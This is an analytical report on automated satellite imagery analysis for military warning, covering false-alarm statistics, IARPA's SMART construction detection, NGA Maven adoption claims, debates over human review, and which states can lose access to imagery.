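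Dividing sightings by looks corrects the average, but a rate based on few looks is still uncertain. With ten looks, there is an 11% chance of seeing no trucks at this depot, and an analyst might conclude that it had closed. With 25 looks, the chance is 0.4%. The looks must also be a fair sample of days. Optical satellites get more clear views in the dry season, so if the army exercises then, the sightings per look will overstate how busy the depot is over the year.

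A site with no earlier sharp images has no baseline for small objects such as vehicles. The first sharp picture may show twenty launchers, but it can't show whether they arrived last week or ten years ago. Coarse images can often show when a large structure appeared, because the American Landsat satellites have covered the world's land for decades and a new building complex is visible at 30-metre resolution, but vehicles are too small to make out in them. As constellations expand into places nobody had watched closely, many of the things they discover will have been there for some time.

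In the largest public example of counting across an archive, Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that tracks vessels, ran detectors over radar images of the world's coastal waters taken from 2017 to 2021 and compared the ships they found with the positions that ships broadcast by radio. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2024 that an estimated 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, as were 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessels. To avoid the error in the depot example, they divided the number of ships detected at each place by the number of times the radar had passed over it.

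That correction has mattered even more since December 2021, when one of the two European radar satellites behind the study failed. Its replacement didn't launch until December 2024, so raw totals of detected ships would have dropped in between because there were fewer images. In 2025, Seguin and colleagues used radar detections from 2022 to 2024 to study coastal marine reserves, and reported in *Science* that about two-thirds of the industrial fishing vessels in them were untracked. Untracked vessels are not necessarily fishing illegally, since many countries don't require all fishing boats to broadcast, and some crews switch off their transmitters to keep rivals from a good fishing ground.

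### Ten thousand sites and thirteen alerts

If counts follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a site with nothing going on will exceed its average by three standard deviations on about one look in 740. Across 10,000 sites checked daily, that produces about 13 alerts a day by chance, or nearly 5,000 a year.

Real sites produce more false alarms. A baseline built on only eight looks is a rough estimate, so the same rule fires by chance on about 1.3% of looks, or nearly 130 alerts a day. Sites that are usually almost empty also cause false alarms. If one vehicle is present on average and arrivals are random, the rule fires at five vehicles, and 10,000 such sites produce about 37 chance alerts a day. A public holiday can also push thousands of sites away from their baselines at once.

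The usual remedy is to require more evidence, which always involves a tradeoff. The table assumes 10,000 sites with long baselines and normal variation. Its last column gives the chance of detecting a real event that raises the count by four standard deviations, such as eight extra vehicles at the garrison above.

| Rule | Chance alerts | Real events caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations, one look | 13 a day | 84% |
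| 4.4 standard deviations, one look | one every 20 days | 34% |
| 3 standard deviations, two looks in a row | one every 55 days | 71%, a look later |

The second rule follows the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alert by the number of sites. It misses two-thirds of the real events. Requiring two looks in a row does much better, provided the event lasts and the second look is independent of the first. The two-look rule would miss a launcher that stops for a few hours, and a two-day trade fair would easily pass the test.

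A less strict correction limits the share of alerts that are false. The program ranks the day's departures by how likely chance alone is to produce them, starting with the least likely. To keep false alerts to about 10%, it requires the first to have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, the second 2 in 100,000, and so on, and it keeps everything down to the last one that passes. On a quiet day this is nearly as strict as Bonferroni. When a hundred garrisons empty at once, it accepts much weaker evidence for each, which is useful if an army is mobilising but unhelpful if the cause is a national holiday. None of these corrections helps with the separate problem that the events most worth warning about are extremely rare.

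### Tip and cue

Operators can also check a doubtful alert by taking a sharper picture. In "tip and cue", they use a cheap, wide view to find places worth checking (the tip), then direct a sharper satellite to them. They do this because they can't photograph everything sharply but can photograph a short list of sites.

General Glen VanHerck, who led the commands responsible for defending North America, described using this method on car parks when he briefed reporters in July 2021 on the third of his Global Information Dominance Experiments. According to the transcript, *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), the software assessed the average number of cars in a car park at a place of interest and monitored it over time. Staff set parameters, and a large enough change would "trip an alert" prompting them to point another sensor, such as a satellite, at the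 site. He said his staff had been doing this for over a year.

VanHerck said the result was extra time, "not minutes and hours, I'm talking days". He said the United States already collected the images. Analysts might not have examined a given picture before, but software now processed it within minutes or close to real time. He acknowledged that the technology was not new and that companies such as Amazon and Google had long pooled data this way.

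The claim about days of warning is plausible for preparations that fill car parks, but there is little evidence for it. The briefing included no figures for how many alerts the system raised or how many were right. The third experiment, which ran from 8 to 15 July 2021 with all 11 American combatant commands, was an exercise. The Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) says it centred on disrupted supply lines, with the Panama Canal as an example, and The Watch (2021), a military journal, reports that real forces responded to simulated threats. An exercise can show that an alert reaches eleven headquarters quickly, but not how often the same settings would trigger alerts in an ordinary month.

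Tip and cue depends on the wide view showing something first, so a single vehicle that covers only a few 3-metre pixels will seldom produce a tip. The trucks may have left by the time the second satellite arrives, so an empty car park could mean that the alert was false or that the picture was taken too late. Chance alerts also use up sharp images, and an operator with twenty spare images a day would lose thirteen of them this way.

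Images ordered because of a tip can also distort the baseline. Suppose the depot from the earlier example is photographed ten times on a routine schedule, with trucks in two of the images, and fifteen more times because of a tip, with trucks in nine. Trucks then appear in 44% of all the images, more than double the true rate of 20%. The baseline should include only the routine images, because the extra ones were taken on days when trucks were already likely to be there.

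### SMART: finding construction anywhere

The most ambitious public attempt to automate the whole sequence is SMART, the Space-Based Machine Automated Recognition Technique. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, runs the programme and asked for proposals in February 2020. An early IARPA page, *Space-based Machine Automated Recognition Technique (SMART)*, described plans to track seven kinds of event, with examples ranging from mining and crop disease to battle damage and human migration. The programme started by tracking heavy construction. One contractor, the satellite operator BlackSky, was to monitor the building of sites such as military bases and airports, according to Via Satellite's *BlackSky Wins IARPA Contract for Program to Automate Imagery Analysis* (2021).

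Construction is harder to detect than an aircraft because no single picture shows all its stages, which run from cleared ground to foundations, a rising structure and a finished building over about two years. The programme used four kinds of imagery. Landsat 8 photographed a site roughly every 15 days at a resolution of 30 metres, and Europe's Sentinel-2 did so every 5 to 10 days at 10 metres. WorldView's pictures were sharp but came only every one to six months, and Planet filled gaps with daily images at 3 to 5 metres.

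Annotators outlined 1,174 construction sites by hand, each larger than 8,000 square metres, and labelled the stages of work as preparation, active construction or completion. The programme had wanted finer stages but dropped them because annotators could not reliably tell them apart in the available images. The median site had 35 labelled observations. Annotators also marked 516 sites with large changes that did not count, such as golf courses, solar farms, new roads and estates of single-family homes. A second, rougher set added more than 28,500 sites.

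Goldberg and colleagues describe how the programme scored the software on finding sites, identifying the current stage of work and predicting when the work would finish. For finding sites, the main score was F1, alongside the number of false alarms per unit of area. F1 ignores the size of sites, so a program could score well by drawing huge outlines that happened to contain one. Another measure therefore records how much of the empty ground the wrong outlines cover.

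The fullest published results come from Kitware, an American software company. Using only the free Landsat and Sentinel-2 images, its system averaged an F1 score of 43% over 17 regions, ranging from 0 to 71%. If precision and recall were equal, that would mean finding 43% of the sites, with 57% of the alerts wrong. Wrong outlines covered 2.5% of the empty ground on average, which in a region of 400 square kilometres is up to 10 square kilometres to check.

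Even this score relied on hindsight. To judge what was happening on a given date, the software used 11 images spread over the three years before and the three years after. That works for studying past construction, but someone who needs a warning doesn't have the later images. Goldberg and colleagues listed processing new images in small batches as they arrive as a next step, and said this was closer to how agencies would use the system.

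Kitware's later version works like tip and cue within the archive. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) explains that it searches at 10 metres, discards outlines smaller than 7,200 square metres or larger than 8 square kilometres, and then examines the remaining candidates at 2 metres to confirm them and date each stage of construction. Over 18 months, its F1 score rose on both the training regions and regions the evaluators had kept back. Kitware's *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* (April 2024) reports that the company exceeded its targets for detecting construction, but does not give the figures.

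The test of BlackSky's system was realistic because evaluators gave it only a region and a time frame, and it had to find its own images. However, *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025) shows example pictures of the system's detections but gives no scores.

IARPA's ambitions went well beyond these results. Its programme page, IARPA's *SMART*, uses the phrase "erasing strategic surprise". The programme's manager, Jack Cooper, was more modest in IARPA (2022), where he said that automated search "won't ever be perfect" but could free analysts for harder questions. The published scores fit his description. A tool that finds perhaps half the construction sites in a region can usefully add to a list that people already keep, but its finding nothing does not prove that nothing is being built.

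### Unusual is not the same as hostile

An alert means that a count, texture or outline differs from those in earlier images by more than a chosen amount. A full car park at a headquarters could result from preparations for an attack, but also from an inspection, a training course, a family open day or the closure of a nearby car park. Measuring the change more precisely does not help analysts tell which explanation is right. For that they need other evidence, such as intercepted messages, activity that an attack would also require at other sites, or knowledge of what happened the last time the car park filled up.

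Researchers are trying to automate some of that interpretation. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*, turned SMART's labels into questions and answers for training a language model, including about 2.3 million that compare two images of a site. They want the model to produce statements such as "this completed building is likely a data center", but have not yet published a measure of its accuracy. Guessing a building's function from its shape is also much easier than guessing why a government is building it now.

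At VanHerck's briefing, a reporter asked whether such a system could become a self-fulfilling prophecy if people who already suspected an adversary read each alert as confirmation. VanHerck replied that humans still made all the decisions. He thought the effect would be the opposite, because commanders who learned of a move days earlier could telephone the other side or position forces to deter it. That works if the alert is right about what the other side is doing. If the car park had filled up for an inspection, repositioning forces would show the other side a real change from the activity it normally observes, which it would then have to explain.

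## How much has automated analysis added to American monitoring?

VanHerck gave no figures for his car-park example, but NGA has since published several about its own software, mostly in testimony to Congress and speeches to industry. These figures are good evidence that many more people now use machine detections, and fair evidence that some targeting teams get results sooner. They include little about whether the United States watches more places or watches them more often, and no error rate for the detectors.

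### Three different cuts of 80 percent

Most of the figures concern NGA Maven, the agency's programme for detecting objects in imagery and video. In March 2026 Markham told Congress that it had more than 30,000 active users and was connected to more than 40 tools belonging to the armed services and combatant commands. Whitworth (2025), in *2025 HASC Testimony on National Security Space Programs*, had reported more than 20,000 users and 35 tools when he was NGA's director, and said the number of users had quadrupled since March 2024. That implies growth from roughly 5,000 users to more than 30,000 in two years. The current number is about twice NGA's workforce, so at least half the users must work elsewhere, presumably in military commands. Neither man defined an active user, so the count might include both people who depend on the detections every day and people who open them once a month.

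*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025) gives more figures, from a speech to an industry conference that May, and Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* gives another figure.

| Claim | Whose measurement | Compared with | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% less time to detect objects, "in some cases" (2026) | Combatant commands, reported by NGA | Not stated | Finding objects of interest |
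| Tools do about 30% of basic analytic work (2026) | NGA | Not stated | General analysis |
| Up to 80% less time for targeting work (2025) | NGA | Not stated | Targeting |
| Minutes instead of hours from sensing to engagement (2025) | One targeting cell in one exercise | Presumably its earlier times | Targeting |
| 80% less lag in running the models (2025) | NGA | A year earlier | Computing for any purpose |
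| 20 people match a cell of more than 2,000 (2025) | NGA's director, about an Army team | The US targeting cell in Iraq in 2003 | Targeting |
| 40% more imagery examined in a year (between 2023 and 2025) | NGA's director | The period before | Mainly finding potential targets |

The 80% figure refers to three different things. Whitworth used it in his speech for the lag in running the models, which depends mostly on computers and code, and in his testimony for a targeting team's whole workflow. In 2026 Markham used it for the time it takes to detect an object. Both men said "as much as" when they described people's work, so the number is a best case. If one headquarters cut its time by 80% and nine others by 10%, the claim would still be true, but the average cut would be only 17%.

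Even if an 80% cut in detection time is real, it shortens the whole job by less than that. Suppose an analyst spends an hour on an image, 20 minutes searching and 40 comparing, judging and writing. The cut would save 16 minutes, about a quarter of the hour. An analyst who spends 50 minutes of the hour scanning desert for launchers would save 40. The software therefore helps most with searches of large areas and much less at sites the analyst already knows well.

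The comparison with Iraq is the loosest. Whitworth said that a team of 20 at the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters at Fort Bragg, had matched or exceeded the 2003 cell's performance, but he did not say whether he meant speed, accuracy or the number of targets. Networks also improved over the two decades between the teams. According to Pierson, evidence that automated detection reduces the number of people needed comes from exercises such as the corps's Scarlet Dragon. The 2003 cell, by contrast, was working in a war.

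Markham's 30% is more useful because it describes a share of the work. However, he was discussing the regional data centres that NGA is installing near military users, so the figure may not apply to the whole agency. If tools did 30% of all the work on each image, the same staff could handle about 43% more images (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). That is close to the 40% that Whitworth reported, though the match may be a coincidence. Both figures suggest that output per analyst has risen by tens of percent at most, and by less if "basic" work is only part of the job.

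The 40% claim is also older than it may look. The Defense Daily report is undated, but Whitworth must have made the remark between January 2023, when NGA took over Maven's imagery work, and November 2025, when Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp succeeded him. Bredenkamp (2026) told Congress that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032, which means growth of at least 20% a year. At that rate, data growth would overtake a single 40% gain in under two years, and analysts would then be examining more images than before the gain but a smaller share of the total.

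### Most of the evidence concerns targeting

In *Transforming Terrain*, the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of a late 2024 conversation, Whitworth described NGA's mission as targeting, warning and safe navigation. He said that warning takes most of the agency's time and energy, but that the main benefit of Maven's computer vision is in "target discovery", the search for things a commander may be allowed to strike. GovCIO Media & Research's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* also quotes him describing Maven as "applied mainly to the targeting cycle".

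The most impressive numbers therefore come from outside the agency's largest mission. A targeting cell in an exercise searches a known battlefield for a short list of objects, while an analyst responsible for warning has to notice something odd at one of thousands of places in peacetime. A faster battlefield search is weak evidence that warning has become easier. ASPEN, NGA's programme for warning, is a five-year modernisation that began in May 2023. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, it is meant to monitor known sites for known behaviour and search unknown places for unknown behaviour. The agency lists these as goals and gives no results.

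Spending also favours the military's planning software. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that the Army bought $795 million worth of licences for the Maven Smart System in one week of May 2025. American forces use the system, made by Palantir, to plan strikes. It combines Maven detections with readiness reports, social media posts and other data. The comparison is rough, because the licences cover much more than imagery.

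Whitworth also mentioned a failure of warning. Russian state media had suggested that the United States helped Ukraine prepare its August 2024 attack into Russia's Kursk region, and he replied that "Kursk was a surprise". Ukrainian units had assembled for the attack in a war that satellites photograph constantly. The episode reveals little about how good the detectors are, because American analysts may have been concentrating on Russian forces. But it does show that a well-photographed army can still surprise an agency that has detectors.

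Software may have helped more with old images. Whitworth said that NGA makes most of its discoveries well after the satellite took the image, when analysts return to the archive to follow up a hint from another kind of intelligence. A detector or similarity search can now check years of images of many sites for what the hint suggests. By May 2025 NGA stored more than 290 petabytes of data with Amazon's cloud service alone. The agency has published no measure of how often such searches succeed.

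### Counts bought by the site

NGA also pays companies to monitor places. The NRO buys commercial satellite images, while NGA buys analysis of them, increasingly through two contracts called Luno A and Luno B. NGA approved ten suppliers for Luno A and 13 for Luno B, which is worth $200 million, and places separate orders with them for particular kinds of information.

The first order under Luno A went to the satellite operator Maxar Intelligence in June 2025. According to Maxar (2025), NGA specifies the locations, and satellites belonging to Maxar and its partner Satellogic photograph them within set periods. Software then marks aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars. Maxar delivers these detections within hours of each image, and NGA can use them to count objects of each kind and look for trends. Counting railcars makes sense because armies move heavy equipment by train.

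In May 2025 NGA also placed a $13.8 million order with the company Ursa to track oil production and storage. The Washington Times (2026) reports a $5.3 million order to Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, for detecting changes to buildings, roads, vegetation and soil in optical and radar images. NGA also offers a commercial service for finding high-risk ships. The service located more than 2,400 vessels of interest in the South China Sea between July and November 2024.

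These purchases are the clearest evidence that automation lets the United States watch more places more often. By an earlier estimate, checking a thousand airfields by hand, at 15 minutes each per day, would take about 30 people. Suppose that a company supplies the counts, and that analysts open an image only when its count is three standard deviations above a baseline of eight earlier looks. Chance alone would produce about 13 alerts a day, which one person could check in a little over three hours. Real changes would add to that, but the work would still be a small fraction of checking every image by hand, provided that analysts left the rest unopened.

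Counting objects at listed sites cannot reveal a site missing from the list, though the terrain-change detection ordered from Vantor might. NGA also needs to know when a supplier changes its detector, so that analysts can recompute the baselines. Maxar named a partner, Enabled Intelligence, to help validate the models, which leaves part of the checking with the supplier's own team. Maxar's announcement gives neither the number of sites nor the accuracy that NGA requires.

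Some of the benefit may be indirect. Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026) quotes Bredenkamp saying that commercial companies' "persistent global monitoring" frees government satellites and staff for problems that companies cannot solve. Commercial results are also unclassified, so NGA can share them with allies. *NGA Expands Access to Commercial Vendors for Satellite Data, AI Analytics* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the agency was opening its purchases of satellite data and analysis to more companies.

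### Reports that no analyst has touched

Some NGA products now reach their readers without any analyst's involvement. In June 2025 Whitworth told a conference that the agency had adopted a standard template for them, labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (short for geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, software fills in a grid on each product to show whether a machine examined the image or only distributed the result. Whitworth said it was important for commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know how such a product had been made, so that they could ask further questions. An NGA spokesperson could not release the template or its full wording.

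The entries in the grid differ greatly. A program that sends out an analyst's finding saves some time and adds little risk, while one that examines the picture and reports what it found, with nobody checking, saves much more time but passes its mistakes to the reader. Whitworth did not say how many products of each kind there are, so his remarks show that NGA circulates them routinely but not how much of analysts' work they have replaced.

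He also said that a human may need to double-check a model in situations "like targeting, like warning, like the safety of navigation". Those are the three missions he had named to the Council on Foreign Relations, so the exception, read literally, covers nearly everything the agency does. The unchecked products may be mostly routine counts at familiar sites, where an error does little harm and can be corrected with the next image.

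Wider use of such speed was still partly an ambition a year later. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, a repost of a May 2026 SpaceNews story, quotes Markham saying that the agency was "looking to" automate certain workflows so that information reached analysts in minutes instead of hours. Ordering a picture can also take longer than analysing it. In exercises in 2024, a simpler ordering tool cut the time to write a satellite image request from 60 minutes to five, a gain unrelated to object detection.

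### Why analysts still search by hand

Pierson, whose information runs to January 2026, gives no percentage for the analysis that people still do by hand. Her account is compatible with Markham's, since tools that do 30% of the basic work leave 70% to people. They disagree about whether that is good progress after nine years of Maven.

Pierson thinks the main obstacles are institutional. Useful imagery is scattered across classification levels, and the rules often keep developers from seeing the pictures they need to retrain a model after an adversary changes its equipment. Labeled images are scarce, especially of objects that only resemble a target. Procurement officials approve a fixed version of a model, as if it were ordinary software, so updates must wait for further reviews. Successful pilot projects seldom become permanent.

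She gives particular weight to accountability. Analysts answer personally for judgements that may lead to military action, and agencies have little guidance on how to use a detector's score or how its errors affect a finished report. An analyst who trusts a wrong detection takes the blame, so checking everything by hand is the safe choice. Professional pride matters too, because agencies train and reward analysts for their own judgement, and few want a career supervising software.

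NGA's leaders have acknowledged several of these problems. *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025* (Albon, 2025) reports that Whitworth wanted more money for computing power and data labelling, and wanted analysts to trust the software more. The agency had already planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling, probably over several years. Worldwide spending on labelling had recently been an estimated $800 million a year.

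Pierson wants agencies to use automated detection for every first search by default and to require a justification for manual scanning. She also wants them to approve models on terms that allow continual retraining, end pilot projects that don't lead to regular use, and put one official in charge. The Pentagon has moved some way towards clearer ownership. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the deputy defence secretary ordered that administration of the Maven Smart System move from NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office by the end of September 2026.

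NGA is also moving in Pierson's direction. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026) reports that Bredenkamp was completing a plan for an "AI first organization", though she said people would stay involved in the most important decisions. *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline* (Novelly, 2026) reports that by June the agency was making AI skills a core expectation of its employees.

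### The case for caution

Pierson writes that models sometimes outperform people working alone, and NGA lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among Maven's achievements, but neither publishes the comparison. Until someone does, it is reasonable for analysts to insist on looking at the images themselves, a habit Pierson calls a form of risk management. Her paper also recommends buying commercial analysis first, and its illustrations come from Vantor, which sells that analysis to NGA. This doesn't make her wrong, but it is a reason to want independent figures. Another reason is that NGA has only begun to accredit models and had accredited just two by May 2025.

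Her proposal carries a particular risk of missed objects. People can reject a false alert, but they can't correct an omission in a picture they never open. Every reviewer in the Missouri experiment missed the same missile site for this reason. Making manual scanning rare would remove the main way of discovering such omissions.

Pierson compares imagery analysis with radiology, where software makes a first pass over a scan and a doctor decides. The comparison is helpful on the division of labour but weaker on safety. Later tests often show whether a patient had a tumour, so hospitals can learn from their mistakes, while an analyst may never find out what was under a camouflage net. Adversaries can also study the sensors and disguise their equipment, a problem radiologists don't face. Whitworth contrasted NGA's work with airport cameras, which photograph willing travellers whose faces fill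 about 80% of the frame. He said NGA looks for objects that fill about 0.00002% of an image. For a tank, that means a scene about 11 kilometres on each side.

Agencies could adopt most of Pierson's plan and still measure what the software misses by having analysts search a random sample of the images in which it found nothing. If they search 300 and also find nothing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 100 such images contains a missed object. For a launcher that might appear in one image in 10,000, they would need to search about 30,000. At 15 minutes each, that would take about four analysts a year, and they would have to start again whenever engineers replaced the model.

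## Which other states can do this, and who can cut off their access?

The United States searches satellite images using its own satellites, its own labeled images and priority access to a large commercial industry. No other government has all three. Others build satellites and software, buy images and analysis from companies, or receive both from an ally. Most combine these routes, and the mix determines who can cut off their access.

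### What is known about China

China has gone furthest by building its own satellites. In its December 2024 report to Congress, the Pentagon counted more than 359 Chinese reconnaissance satellites as of January 2024, over three times the number in 2018. The US Space Force put the total above 510 in 2025. Both counts cover satellites capable of reconnaissance, so they presumably include commercial ones, such as the more than a hundred in the company Chang Guang's Jilin-1 fleet. The totals roughly indicate how often China can photograph a place, but not how sharp the pictures are or whether anyone examines them.

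China launched Yaogan-41 in December 2023 into an orbit 36,000 kilometres high, where it stays over the same part of the Earth. Chinese state media said it was for crop estimates and disaster relief. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggested soon afterwards that it could follow objects the size of a car. By the usual formula for telescope resolution, seeing a 4.5-metre car from that height takes a mirror about 5 metres wide, twice the width of the Hubble telescope's. A one-metre mirror would show a 150-metre warship as a streak about seven pixels long. Tracking ships from that orbit is therefore plausible, but tracking cars would take an exceptionally large telescope, and nobody outside China has seen the one on Yaogan-41.

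Chinese military researchers publish a lot about the software. ATRNet-STAR, the large collection of radar images of vehicles, comes from the National University of Defense Technology, which is part of the armed forces. According to Kong (2026), in *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting*, a military university's journal described the Air Target Agent System, which uses a language model to run image-analysis tools. But Wang Lei, a researcher on the system, said larger-scale, real use was something to explore in future.

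The most pointed public example is a dataset named Zhousidun ("shield of Zeus"), the usual Chinese name for Aegis, the American naval air-defence system. It holds about 600 pictures of American and allied destroyers, some from satellites and some from lower angles, with boxes drawn around critical parts such as radars and missile launchers. For *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (2024), Gupta, Walker and colleagues trained a standard open-source detector on the pictures to find out what the dataset's makers could do with them.

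Labels on a destroyer's radar panels are useful for choosing where on the ship to aim, not for counting ships in a harbour, since a destroyer that has lost its radar can hardly defend itself. The main radar panels on an American destroyer are under 4 metres across and stand almost upright on the sides of the superstructure, so they are barely visible from a satellite overhead but would be visible to a camera on a drone or missile. Any link to targeting is inferred from the labels, however. The collection has only six hundred pictures, and students could have made it. Nothing public ties it to a weapon or a military unit.

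Purchases are somewhat better evidence of use than papers. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, searched about 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020 and found 343 AI-related contracts, with intelligence and reconnaissance among the main uses. A contract shows that some unit wanted a product and paid for it, but not that the product worked.

Pierson writes that rival powers are already building AI-enabled sensing into military command, citing a 2019 think-tank paper and a 2025 report by a congressional commission. Her description of Chinese forces following troop movements across a theatre while Americans wait for human review is a hypothetical scenario, though it may be accurate. Public evidence shows that China has the satellites, the researchers and an interest in American ships, but there is almost no public evidence of how well its armed forces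 routinely search their archive.

### Radar satellites from Finland, software from Kraków

Poland, for example, buys the parts and runs them itself. In May 2026 its army received MikroSAR, a system of four radar satellites from the Finnish company ICEYE. Four satellites soon produce more radar images than a small staff can examine. In November the Polish military hired SATIM, a Kraków company that makes software for reading radar images, as Adamowski (2026) reported in *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery*.

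The contract is worth just over 15 million zloty (about $4 million), according to Spider's Web's *Wojsko będzie widzieć przez chmury* (2026). The software marks ships, aircraft and vehicles, sends alerts, and writes reports in a format that other military programs can read. Spider's Web cautions that the software can misidentify objects and that people have to weigh its results against other information.

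Germany is buying a service under a contract worth almost $2 billion, in which a joint venture between ICEYE and the German arms maker Rheinmetall will own and operate a radar constellation named SPOCK 1 for the German military until the end of 2030. Breaking Defense's *Germany awards ICEYE Rheinmetall almost 2B for new SAR satellite network* (2025) reports that the price includes ground stations and "AI-driven image evaluation", and that the main purpose is to protect Germany's brigade in Lithuania. SATIM supplies the analysis software here too, under an agreement that Rheinmetall (2025) announced in December, and Rheinmetall will run the system itself in Germany.

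By October 2026 the German armed forces had access to radar satellites through the SPOCK 1 programme, according to hartpunkt's *Rheinmetall ICEYE Space Solutions stellt Bundeswehr mit SPOCK 1 Zugriff auf SAR-Satelliten* (2026). Production of the first dedicated satellite was due to start only in summer 2026, so the early images probably come from satellites ICEYE already had in orbit.

Two neighbouring armies that watch the same Russian and Belarusian forces will therefore rely on one small company's detectors. If those detectors miss a particular launcher under some kinds of tree cover, both armies may miss it, and their agreement would be weaker confirmation than it seemed. Retraining the detectors on each army's own images could reduce this problem. Intelligence Online's *SATIM autorise les services à entraîner son IA d'imagerie satellitaire SAR* (2026) reports that SATIM was about to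 present a tool that lets intelligence services retrain its detectors without showing the company their images. The services would still have to supply the labels.

On 27 November Poland also signed a five-year contract, worth about $300 million, for Palantir's Maven Smart System, which Poland has renamed Saturn. Großwald's *Poland Signs a Five-Year Contract With Palantir for the Maven Smart System* (2026) quotes the defence minister's assurance that all keys, servers and information will stay with the Polish armed forces. That would make it hard for anyone abroad to read Poland's data or lock its officers out. Poland will presumably still depend on an American company for updates, and without them a detector gets worse as the equipment it looks for changes.

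The United Arab Emirates has taken a similar approach and gone further with satellites. Space42, an Emirati company, operates five radar satellites with 25-centimetre resolution, which entered full operation on 9 June 2026 (Kelevitch 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). The company says its AI platform turns raw data into usable intelligence within minutes. The Emirates decide what to photograph, and Washington cannot switch the satellites off. But ICEYE helped make them, and so far only assembly and testing have moved to the Emirates, while the design is still Finnish.

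Kelevitch finds the same pattern across the region. Pakistan launched five imaging satellites in the 16 months to April 2026, all on Chinese rockets. French and Italian manufacturers built Turkey's sharpest optical satellite. Saudi Arabia, which has few satellites of its own, signed a defence agreement with both countries in August, and Kelevitch reads this partly as a way to borrow theirs. In his view the Gulf states have only "changed creditors", swapping dependence on American permission for dependence on Finnish export policy, Chinese rockets and Turkish priorities. This is commentary, and it slightly understates the change, because a supplier who withholds the next satellite does much less immediate damage than one who withholds tomorrow's picture.

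A state with no satellites can buy images from a reseller. The American company SkyFi offers armed forces images and analysis from more than 50 commercial suppliers through one ordering system. In an interview for CPM Defence Network's *SkyFi* (2026), Kate van Dam, who runs its government business, said that buyers were often held back by procurement, security certification, separate contracts with each supplier, and licences that restrict passing images on, rather than by the satellites themselves. Her company sells a remedy for these problems, but the licence restrictions matter to anyone who hopes to share images with a friendly state.

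### Ukraine in March 2025

Receiving images from an ally is the cheapest option, but it gives a state the least control over its access. Ukraine had accounts in Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery, a service through which the NGA shares commercial images that the US government has paid for. On 7 March 2025, Maxar, the satellite company that supplied much of the service's imagery, confirmed that the US government had suspended those accounts.

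After President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in public at the White House on 28 February, the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing, including access to the images, to push Ukraine towards negotiations with Russia. On 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia, it agreed to lift both pauses, and Ukraine regained access to the images soon afterwards.

The interruption lasted about a week. It required no order to any satellite operator, because NGA was the customer and could remove a user itself. Ukraine had other sources, including an ICEYE radar satellite that a Ukrainian charity had paid for in 2022, and it could still try to buy images directly. But an army that uses satellite images to pick targets needs them within hours or days, and a new purchase takes time to arrange.

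### Withheld images in the Iran war

The next interruption affected paying customers. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at American bases in the Gulf. Planet's customers could normally get its sharp pictures a few hours after a satellite took them. On 6 March the company imposed a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states, according to *US Satellite Firm Blacks Out Iran War Images Per US Government Request*. Four days later it lengthened the delay to two weeks and widened it to cover the Middle East. Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians, according to Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026).

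On 4 April Planet told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the conflict region, including everything since 9 March. This time it was complying with a US government request (Shakil 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Planet would release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

A two-week delay makes an image nearly useless for warning, but analysts can still use it later to work out what is normal at a site. An indefinite block leaves a gap in the archive, so analysts have no recent baseline to compare with counts taken after the gap.

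SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored its Middle East images by 5 July. The restoration was either partial or short-lived, because on 30 November Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet had limited distribution at Washington's request. It said the limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where images help people assess harm to civilians.

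Officials said throughout that Iran might use the pictures to aim at American forces. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) offers a less flattering motive in its headline. Both could be true, because a picture of a damaged air base helps an enemy aim again and also embarrasses the base's owner.

It is doubtful that the block worked. Kelevitch recounts a *Washington Post* investigation from May that found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. The reporters started with 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated outlets had published, and checked 109 of them against free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 in case they were forged. Some of the Iranian images may date from before the April block, but Iran clearly had access to satellite images. In September, SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery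 Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) named one likely source.

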